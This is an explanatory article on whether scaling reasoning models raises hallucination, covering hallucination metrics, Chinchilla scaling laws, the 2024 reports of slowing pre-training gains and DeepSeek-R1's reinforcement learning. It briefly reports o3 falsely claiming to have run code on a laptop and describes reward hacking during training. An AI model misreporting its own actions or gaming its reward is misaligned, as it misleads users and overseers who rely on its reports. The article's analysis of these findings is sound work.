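# Will scaling up reasoning models increase hallucination? The evidence, and the slowdown in conventional scaling behind the question

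## What the question asks, and how hallucination is counted

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had a hallucination rate of 33% on an in-house test about people, compared with 16% for the older o1 (OpenAI, 2025). Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and technology journalists soon asked whether scaling up such models would make hallucination worse.

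In its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, OpenAI called for more research into the cause of the results. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported this as a need to understand why "scaling up reasoning models" appears to worsen hallucination, which introduced a cause that OpenAI had not identified.

### From language model to reasoning model

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers build it in stages. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text isn't labeled true or false, so the model learns only from examples of fluent language. Developers call the resulting model a base model.

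Later training stages change how the base model responds. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A score that depends only on whether the final answer is right is called an outcome reward. Developers can also use distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

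A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its answer. Almost any language model will produce one if asked for intermediate steps, but a reasoning model's training has shaped those steps. OpenAI says that its o-series models, which include o1 and o3, learn through reinforcement learning to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Other developers fine-tune on worked examples first, or rely on distillation. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a review of 312 papers and company reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a label such as "reinforcement learning only" describes a whole training recipe. Data, rewards and optimisation methods often change too, so a difference in results between two recipes does not show which component caused it.

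### What "scaling up" can mean

For years, scaling a language model meant pre-training a larger one on more text with more computing power. Reports that this conventional scaling was yielding smaller gains helped push developers towards reasoning models. Developers can also scale reasoning training by running reinforcement learning for longer or on more problems. Or, without changing the model, they can let it write a longer chain of thought for each answer, which raises test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while answering.

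Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, makes similar distinctions based on how computing power is used. He separates pre-training from running the model, which he divides into running it for users and running it inside the laboratory as part of training. Reinforcement learning belongs in the last category because the model has to generate a large number of attempts to be scored.

These kinds of scaling need not affect hallucination in the same way. A larger base model usually retains more facts. OpenAI was not surprised that o4-mini, a small model it released alongside o3, did worse than o1 on the test about people, because smaller models have less knowledge of the world and tend to hallucinate more. A longer chain of thought gives an unchanged model more chances to recall or check a fact, but also more chances to introduce an error. More reasoning training changes the model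 itself and may change how readily it answers.

In practice, developers combine the kinds of scaling. By early 2026, they were widely scaling the computing power models use while answering, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A new release may also have a different base model and more reasoning training than the last. OpenAI's account of how it trained o3 and o4-mini gives no figures for any of these changes, so comparing o3 with o1 cannot show which kind of scaling, if any, raised the hallucination rate.

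### Three claims inside one question

The worry about reasoning and hallucination also conflates three claims of different strength. The weakest is that reasoning training raises hallucination, meaning that a model gives more false answers after the training than before. A stronger claim is that more reasoning training raises hallucination further. The strongest is a forecast that the rise will continue in future models.

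The modest claim could be true even if the claim about dose is false. Reasoning training might cause a single jump in hallucination, after which further training makes no difference or even reverses part of the increase. Even a proven effect of dose wouldn't settle the forecast, because developers can change what they reward, train models to answer "I don't know", or connect them to a search engine, and any of these could outweigh the effect.

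A falling hallucination rate wouldn't establish the effect of reasoning training either. A decline across several years of releases would be evidence against the forecast, but reasoning training could still have raised the rate while something else lowered it by more. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the safety report, described hallucinations as having "become less common", which is evidence about the trend but doesn't show what caused it.

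Testing the causal claims requires comparing models that differ in their reasoning training and little else. Yu and colleagues make the general point that comparing complete systems shows only the combined effect of all their differences. The o1 and o3 figures come from that kind of comparison, so they are consistent with all three claims but don't establish any of them.

### False about the world, or unfaithful to a source

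The word "hallucination" covers two failures that need different tests. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls them factuality hallucination, where the text conflicts with facts about the world, and faithfulness hallucination, where it departs from what the user supplied. An answer can have one failure without the other. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), a document says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

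A closed-book test, which allows no search, documents or tools, measures factual hallucination. A faithfulness test gives the model a text and checks its answer or summary against that text. Reasoning could plausibly affect the two differently. A model can use a chain of thought to compare a summary with its source line by line, but it can't deduce the birthday of someone it has learned nothing about.

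Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, reserves the term for output that conflicts with the model's training data or its input, and treats truth about the world as a separate problem. Suppose that in December 2024 a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model whose training data ends in September 2023 answers Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but it matches the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. The distinction matters in practice because learning to abstain reduces hallucination in this sense without adding any knowledge. But outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data. Most closed-book tests compare the answer with a reference answer, and would mark Tokyo wrong.

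Both kinds of test miss some false statements. TechSpot reported that Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, had recorded o3 claiming to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro "outside of ChatGPT", which it could not do. A quiz about people or history would not elicit such a claim. A false claim of this kind also does not prove an intention to mislead. Yu and colleagues reserve the word "deception" for cases with evidence of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation.

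### Correct, wrong and abstained

A model asked a factual question with a single right answer can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces SimpleQA, an OpenAI test that grades answers this way. One of its 4,326 short questions is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "I don't know the answer to that question" counts as not attempted. A reply that names Weghorst but adds, with a hedge, that Virgil van Dijk also scored counts as incorrect, because an answer that contradicts the reference is wrong even if it expresses doubt.

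Let *c*, *w* and *a* stand for the numbers of correct, wrong and abstained replies. There are three natural ways to turn them into a rate of error:

$$\text{wrong-answer share} = \frac{w}{c+w+a}$$

$$\text{error rate among attempts} = \frac{w}{c+w}$$

$$\text{wrong-when-not-right rate} = \frac{w}{w+a}$$

All three rates start from the number of wrong answers but divide it by different totals. The wrong-answer share divides it by all the questions asked, the error rate among attempts divides it by the questions the model tried to answer, and the wrong-when-not-right rate divides it by all the replies that were not correct.

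The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. On a test of 100 questions, Model A might get 80 right and 12 wrong and abstain on 8, while Model B might get 30 right and 20 wrong and abstain on 50.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share | 12/100 = 12% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Error rate among attempts | 12/92 = 13% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Wrong-when-not-right rate | 12/20 = 60% | 20/70 = 29% |

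Model A gives fewer false answers, and users have much better reason to trust the answers it gives. Yet its wrong-when-not-right rate is about twice as high. Model A failed to answer only 20 questions correctly, but it guessed wrongly on 12 of them. Model B failed to answer 70 correctly and abstained on most of those. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly on the questions it doesn't get right, regardless of how many such questions there are.

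In published results too, the ranking of two models can reverse depending on whether wrong answers are counted as a share of all questions or only of those answered. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, got 5.1% of questions right and 19.6% wrong and abstained on the rest. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 60.8% wrong and abstained on 1%. Haiku got a much smaller share of all questions wrong, but it was wrong on about 79% of the questions it answered, against about 61% for GPT-4o.

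All three rates are called the "hallucination rate". OpenAI's article on why models hallucinate uses the term for the wrong-answer share. Bang and colleagues use it for the error rate among attempts, and one of the two rates in *KGHaluBench* (2026), another benchmark, also leaves abstentions out of the denominator. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a closed-book benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses it for the wrong-when-not-right rate, counting partly correct answers in the denominator but not the numerator. Version 1.1, current in late 2026, keeps that formula. The system card for o3 was vaguer, defining its rate as "checking how often the model hallucinated". The blogger Willison (2025) could find no further published details of the test about people.

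The shared name has led to mistakes. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the Artificial Analysis rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but reports 54% accuracy and a rate of 88% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. These add up to more than 100%, so they cannot both be shares of the same questions. The rate's denominator is the questions the model failed to answer correctly. These made up 46% of the total, and 88% of 46% means the model answered about 40% of all questions wrongly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* interprets the 88% as a sign of overconfidence rather than ignorance, which is much closer to what the formula measures.

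Any of these rates can mislead without accuracy beside it, because a model that abstained on every question would have a wrong-answer share of zero and be useless. Jackson and colleagues address this with a net score, which subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of correct ones and divides by the total number of questions, on a scale from −100 to 100. Model A would score 68 and model B would score 10.

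A hallucination rate also depends on the test's questions and instructions. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four replies from OpenAI's own models got wrong, so a wrong-answer share of 50% does not mean that half of a model's everyday answers are false. AA-Omniscience tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong, which should produce more abstentions than the question alone would.

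How well a model can follow such an instruction depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model states 75% confidence in each of a hundred answers, about 75 of them will be correct. Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence.

For the question about reasoning, the three counts are useful mainly because they distinguish changes that a single rate would conflate. Suppose that new training leads model B to guess on all 50 questions where it used to abstain, and that 15 of the guesses are right. Accuracy rises from 30% to 45% and the wrong-answer share from 20% to 55%, though the model has lost no knowledge. If the training had instead damaged its memory, correct answers would have turned into wrong ones and accuracy would have fallen. OpenAI's remark about o3 resembles the guessing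 case. It said that the model tended to make more claims overall, and so produced more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones.

Or suppose that model B learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to abstain on, and nothing else changes. It now has 50 correct, 20 wrong and 30 abstained. It gives as many false answers as before, but its wrong-when-not-right rate has risen from 29% to 40%.

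Reasoning models with almost the same accuracy can also abstain at very different rates. OpenAI's article compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%.

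## Evidence that enlarging conventional models was returning less

In November 2024, after years in which conventional scaling had driven progress, several news organisations reported that it was returning less. This could mean that each increase in computing power was improving models less than the last, as the standard formulas predict, or that new models were falling short even of those predictions. Only the second would show that scaling had stopped working as expected, and the reports did not include the measurements needed to establish it.

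### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it. The usual measure of performance is loss, and a lower loss is better. During pre-training, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always narrowed the choice to seven equally likely tokens, one of them correct, would have a loss of ln 7, or about 1.95.

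*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss follows a power law in model size, amount of training text and computing power. Multiplying one of these by a fixed factor divides the loss by another fixed factor, as long as the others don't hold the model back. Some of the trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, so developers could estimate how well a large model would perform before paying to train it.

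The paper also recommended using most of any extra computing power to train a larger model. Under its recommendation, a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that model size and the amount of text should instead grow in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 3.2 times larger and use about 3.2 times as much text.

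Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues lowered it on the same schedule for every model, so their results for small amounts of text came from the middle of long runs, before the rate had come down. This made short training look less effective than it is. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

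Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

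They summarised their results in a formula:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- *L* is the predicted loss at the end of pre-training.
- *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that would remain for an ideal model. It corresponds to the unpredictability of the text itself, since even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word.
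- *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss that comes from limited training.
- *A*, *B*, α and β, like *E*, are constants that the researchers estimate from their training runs.

### The corrected constants and a worked example

The published constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) checked them by reconstructing 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart. The formula fitted those runs badly, for two reasons. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 inflated the last term by about 13% for a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens. The original team had also averaged the errors across runs instead of summing them, so the fitting software stopped before reaching the best values. One of the lead authors of the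 2022 paper confirmed the second mistake.

The new estimates were *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. The faulty constants implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, which agrees with the other two methods in the 2022 paper and supports its practical advice.

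With the published constants, the formula gives this loss for a model of Chinchilla's size:

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Suppose a developer makes both the model and its training text ten times larger, which takes about 100 times the compute, and then does the same again.

| Constants | Chinchilla's size | 100 times the compute | 10,000 times the compute | First gain | Second gain |
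|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Published fit before rounding | 1.92 | 1.81 | 1.75 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Corrected | 1.97 | 1.89 | 1.85 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

All three sets of constants give the same pattern. The second step takes 100 times as much compute as the first and brings about half the gain, or slightly less. A tenfold increase multiplies the size term by 10^−0.34, or about 0.46, and the text term by 10^−0.28, or about 0.52. Each step therefore roughly halves the gap between the model's loss and the floor *E*, so the next step gains about half as much.

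Diminishing returns are thus part of the law. If models followed it exactly, each new generation would cost far more than the last and reduce the loss by less. To show that the law had broken, someone would have to measure a large model's loss and find it above the predicted curve.

The correction changes long-range predictions more than predictions for the next model. The published formula predicts a loss of 1.75 after two steps, but the corrected formula puts the lowest reachable loss at about 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. If the correction is right, no amount of scaling on similar text would lower the loss to 1.75.

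Both versions are also extrapolations, because the largest model in the fit had about 16 billion parameters. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer one. In one test of predictions far outside the fitted range, the older formula's error was about six times as large, though in another the two formulas performed nearly equally. The advice about proportions has been more stable than the exact curve. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work that reproduced the advice and found it robust to sizable perturbations.

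### What the November 2024 reports claimed

The reports concerned unreleased models at three companies and relied mainly on anonymous sources. The most detailed was a Bloomberg article, which TechCentral republished. In September, OpenAI had finished an initial round of training for a very large model known internally as Orion. Two people familiar with the matter said the model had missed the company's performance targets and had done poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training. They also said OpenAI did not so far consider it as big a step up as GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5.

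The coding result came from an unfinished version of Orion. The fuller text that NDTV published dates the result to late summer, and OpenAI was still putting Orion through months of post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model responds.

The Information had reported similar doubts a few days earlier. In passages quoted in Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall*, OpenAI employees who had used or tested Orion said it improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said it was better at language tasks but might not beat earlier models at coding. The two news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements.

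Bloomberg's evidence about Google was weaker. Three people said the next version of Gemini was falling short of internal expectations, but the article included no test results or description of those expectations. A Google DeepMind spokesman said the company was pleased with Gemini's progress.

Bloomberg's account of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus came closest to a claim about scaling itself. One person said the model had beaten its predecessor in Anthropic's evaluations, but by less than it should have, given its size and its cost to build and run. Bloomberg gave no figures for the expected improvement or the shortfall. Anthropic had removed wording about the model's planned release from its website, which a spokesman called a marketing decision. The company never released Claude 3.5 Opus, and its next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025.

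Bloomberg named two main causes. The first was that developers were struggling to find new, high-quality text written by people. Two sources attributed Orion's weak coding partly to a shortage of code to train on. The second was cost, since a modest improvement might not justify the expense of building and running a much larger model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said companies would spend $100 million on training a leading model in 2024 and $100 billion in the coming years.

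Either cause could slow progress even if the scaling law still holds. A shortage of text prevents a developer from increasing *D*, the amount of training data, in line with the law, and rising costs make the predicted gains harder to justify. The sources said that results fell short of hopes. That is good evidence that people inside the companies were disappointed, but it doesn't show whether the models' loss had departed from the predicted curve.

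### Sutskever's diagnosis and the supply of text

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start a laboratory called Safe Superintelligence, made the stronger claim on the record, telling Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued, in a passage that Platformer quoted. In Sutskever's view, the industry needed something new to scale: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." The following month, in a talk at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Sutskever predicted that pre-training in its current form would end because computing power was growing while the supply of text was not. Sutskever said there is only one internet and compared its contents to a fossil fuel.

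Sutskever had more direct experience of large training runs than almost anyone, so his testimony is worth taking seriously. But the future of his company, Safe Superintelligence, depended on finding a different approach, and neither statement came with data.

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) forecast that, if existing trends continued, sometime between 2026 and 2032 training sets would grow as large as the whole stock of public human-written text. Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, put the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with wide uncertainty.

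The worked example shows how quickly scaling can use up such a stock. The first hundredfold increase in compute requires 14 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used in 2024 to train the smallest Llama 3 model (15 trillion). The second requires 140 trillion, nearly half of Epoch AI's estimated total, and a third would require 1,400 trillion, several times that total.

Developers often train on far more text than the 20 tokens per parameter that minimise loss for a given training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* gives a figure of about 1,875 for that small Llama 3 model. Reaching a given loss by training a small model for longer costs more, but the model is then cheaper to run for millions of users. Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock of text to run out slightly earlier if developers keep training this way.

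Running out of new human text would not necessarily stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues argue that developers could generate synthetic text, use transfer learning from fields with plentiful data, or extract more from each token. Bloomberg's sources were less hopeful about synthetic text. Lila Tretikov, head of AI strategy at the investment firm New Enterprise Associates, said that developers could generate plenty of synthetic data but struggled to get unique, high-quality datasets without human guidance.

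### Why laboratory leaders denied a wall

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the reports by posting "There is no wall." Amodei said on a podcast that scaling laws are "empirical regularities", not laws of the universe. Amodei would bet on them continuing to hold but wasn't certain, and acknowledged that the industry might run out of data.

Both had reasons to sound confident. Platformer pointed out that Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time, although it also thought the company less prone to exaggeration than some of its rivals. Altman's denial was compatible with much of what the reports had claimed, because OpenAI had recently released a preview of o1 and could expect rapid progress from reasoning even if larger pre-training runs were disappointing.

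A better argument against the idea of a wall is that small changes in loss can accompany large changes in ability. Loss is an average over every token. Many tokens are easy for any decent model, and others, such as an arbitrary name, are close to unguessable. The few tokens that depend on following an argument or knowing an obscure fact matter a great deal to users but have little effect on the average.

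With the published constants, the formula puts Gopher's loss at about 1.99 and Chinchilla's at about 1.94. The difference of 0.06 is about as large as the gain from the second hundredfold step in the worked example, and Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher on MMLU. With the corrected constants, the difference is only 0.03, smaller than the gain from that second step. So improvements that look small at the far end of the curve could still be worth having.

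The gap between loss and ability can also hurt developers. A model can get better at predicting text overall but improve little at a particular skill. One OpenAI employee suspected this had happened with Orion and coding. If customers pay for that skill, the model may disappoint them even if its loss falls exactly as the scaling law predicts.

### GPT-4.5 and the price of scale

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, allowing outsiders to test it. The company called the model its "largest and best model for chat yet" and said it came from scaling up pre-training, without the reasoning training that o1 had received. The announcement compared it with the older GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model set to reason at length.

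| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Launch-period price per million output tokens | $10 | $150 | $4.40 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly better than GPT-4o on all three tests, and OpenAI also reported that it hallucinated less. Its smallest gain was on the software test, which fits the earlier reports about coding. But GPT-4.5 cost 15 times as much per output token as GPT-4o, and o3-mini beat it on every test in the table at a small fraction of the price per token. The price gap per answer was somewhat smaller, because a reasoning model produces many more tokens for each answer. Even so, developers had an obvious reason to spend their next increase in compute on reasoning, at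 least for science, mathematics and code.

The results look less like a failure of the scaling law given how much compute was added. On the day of the release, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company, wrote that each half-point in a GPT version number had meant roughly ten times more pre-training compute. By that estimate, compute grew a hundredfold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 but only tenfold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The Information had therefore compared Orion's improvement with the improvement from a much larger increase in compute.

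Bloomberg's comparison with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was fairer. But under the scaling law's published constants, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by only about 70% as much as the one before. A developer using the formula would therefore expect, roughly, a smaller step forward than GPT-4 had been.

In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer API in July because the newer GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many tasks at a much lower cost. Improvements in data and training methods had matched much of what GPT-4.5 gained from its larger training run. This is a serious commercial objection to scaling by size alone, but it doesn't show that a large run using the improved methods would also have disappointed.

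### Whether larger runs paid off later

The next strong evidence came from Google's Gemini 3, released in November 2025. The investment firm Bridgewater described it as the first model to make effective use of significantly more pre-training compute than GPT-4o, and noted sizable gains in capability. The qualification about effective use matters because GPT-4.5 had presumably also used more compute than GPT-4o. According to Bridgewater, OpenAI and others had run into trouble with their training pipelines, such as how they cleaned and selected data and tuned their algorithms, and Google had solved the problem. If that is right, engineering problems largely caused the slowdown of 2024.

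Oriol Vinyals, a Google DeepMind research leader who co-wrote the Chinchilla paper, made a similar claim when Gemini 3 came out. He attributed the improvement over Gemini 2.5 to better pre-training and post-training, said it was as large as any the team had seen, and added that there were "no walls in sight". Vinyals knew how Google had built the model, but he also had a product to promote. And because both kinds of training had improved, the overall gain doesn't show how much came from pre-training.

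Google then funded a still larger run. In July 2026 its parent company, Alphabet, confirmed that it had begun its "most ambitious pre-training run yet" for Gemini 4, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reported that Alphabet had also raised its capital spending forecast for the year to between $195 billion and $205 billion. This spending shows that Google still expected large runs to be worth the money, though much of it goes on computers that also serve customers.

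Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the new model 53 points on the firm's general index of capability. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class, had come out a little over seven months earlier and scored 30. The firm attributed the gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance on agentic tasks. Argon also averaged 62,000 output tokens per task, compared with 27,000 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the same score. Argon's score therefore reflects test-time compute and later training as well as whatever the larger pre-training run contributed.

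In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had been rising at a steady rate and that Argon had scored above the trend. In October 2026, the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment, not to AI speeding up its research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" among its main findings.

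A month later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. The two accounts could both be true, because AI tools could contribute a great deal to progress without making it faster overall. But together they make it harder to attribute the improvement to any one cause.

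Sutskever's claim of a plateau has therefore proved a poor description of what large developers could achieve, though the narrower complaint about cost has held up better. Google's models kept improving by large amounts as it spent more on pre-training, but GPT-4.5 showed that a larger model could be poor value when cheaper methods were available. It is still unclear how much of the later improvement came from pre-training, because "more compute" can mean a larger base model, longer reinforcement learning or more experiments during development. Separating these would require base models that differ only in the scale of their pre-training, as in the Chinchilla experiments, but at the size of today's largest models.

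## The turn to reasoning training, and how its own returns scale

Reasoning training gave developers a second way to use computing power to improve models, and in 2024 it still took little compute. Its returns also diminish. It works best on a strong base model, which complicates the common story that laboratories turned to reasoning because pre-training had stopped producing gains.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

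OpenAI has published little about how it trains its reasoning models. The fullest account of a comparable model comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, while R1, the more polished version, went through several further stages. Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that the company had pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

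R1-Zero's training repeated one loop:

1. The model receives a problem with a checkable answer and writes 16 separate attempts, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
2. A program gives each attempt a score of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. A second score, with equal weight, rewards the model for putting its reasoning between the required markers.
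3. The program compares each attempt's score with the average for the group.
4. Training changes the model's parameters so that above-average attempts become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The comparison in the third step produces a number called the advantage, which sets the direction and strength of the change:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

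Here *r*ᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, and std is the standard deviation of the group's scores. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and we ignore the formatting score, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, giving each right attempt an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is about +3.87, so training reinforces a rare success much more strongly. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

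The method, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also limits how much a single update can change the model. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 updates.

Each update used 512 attempts at 32 problems. Over 10,400 updates, R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

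R1-Zero's reinforcement learning included no examples of how to reason, and a chain of thought with a mistake in the middle earned full credit if the final answer was right. Even so, the chains grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, but they also acknowledge that the base model was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, along with some web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. That data probably included plenty of worked reasoning.

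R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English within a single chain of thought and performed poorly at tasks such as writing. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples and then ran reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, keeping only those with correct answers, and added about 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then fine-tuned the base model on all of these examples and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. Any change in hallucination between the base model and R1 could therefore have come from the fine-tuning.

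### Where checkable answers come from

The loop needs a quick and reliable way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Mathematics problems allow this when the answer is a number or a formula, and programming problems allow it because a computer can run the code against test cases. DeepSeek's training data included 26,000 mathematics problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 15,000 logic problems and 8,000 bugs to fix. The company left out mathematical proofs because they were hard to check.

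Writing tasks have no answer key, so for general requests DeepSeek used reward models, which are trained to predict which replies a judge would prefer. A model in training can learn to exploit a reward model's flaws, which is called reward hacking. In one DeepSeek experiment, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second round.

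Many factual questions have short answers that a program or another model can compare with a reference, and Guo and colleagues found that a language model made this comparison well for answers of a phrase or a sentence. Yet DeepSeek put factual question answering in its general data, alongside creative writing and role-play, and rewarded those responses for helpfulness. The checkable data did include some knowledge questions, as multiple-choice items, but most of the reward for being right came from problems that a model can work out, which is a different skill from recalling an obscure date. And under a rule that gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer.

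OpenAI's first reasoning model was similarly uneven. Human graders preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some tasks involving ordinary language.

### What OpenAI showed with o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on 12 September with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME. One plotted accuracy against the compute used in reinforcement learning, and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, roughly along a straight line. With one attempt per problem, the finished model scored 74.4%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83.3%.

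The horizontal axes were logarithmic, a choice that Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* calls very unusual. On such an axis, each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. A straight line therefore has the form

$$\text{accuracy} = a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

where *C* is compute, *a* is the accuracy at one unit of compute, and *b* is the number of percentage points gained from each tenfold increase. OpenAI put no compute figures on the charts, so the numbers below are invented, with *a* = 40 and *b* = 15.

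| Compute | Accuracy | Extra compute since the last row | Extra compute per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | | |
| 10 | 55% | 9 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 70% | 90 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 85% | 900 | 60 |

The gain is the same in every row, but each point takes ten times as much compute as in the row before. Returns are therefore diminishing, even though the line on the chart is straight. The line can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

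The same arithmetic applies to thinking time, which the developer or user pays for again with every answer. ARC Prize, which runs a visual puzzle benchmark, took 70 hours to test o1 on 400 puzzles, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o.

Developers could accept these returns because they had been spending very little on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek put the cost of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. This training used about 3.75% as much compute as pre-training the base model. Ten times as much reinforcement learning would have raised the combined compute for the two stages by only about a third, but a second tenfold increase would have more than tripled that new total.

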